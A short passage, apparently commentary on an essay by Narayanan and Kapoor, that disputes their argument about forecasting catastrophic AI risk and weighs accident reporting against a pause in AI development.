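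The lack of a reference class doesn't show that the risk is low. If no past cases apply, historical data can't support an estimate of one in a million any more than an estimate of 10 percent. A reader's comment below the essay raises this objection, asking how, if forecasts are unreliable, anyone can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

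Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and say they therefore left out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But who has to justify a policy has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader accepts this but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Better reporting of AI accidents would probably pass both tests. A long pause in AI development would fail the first, so the case for a pause depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unreliable.
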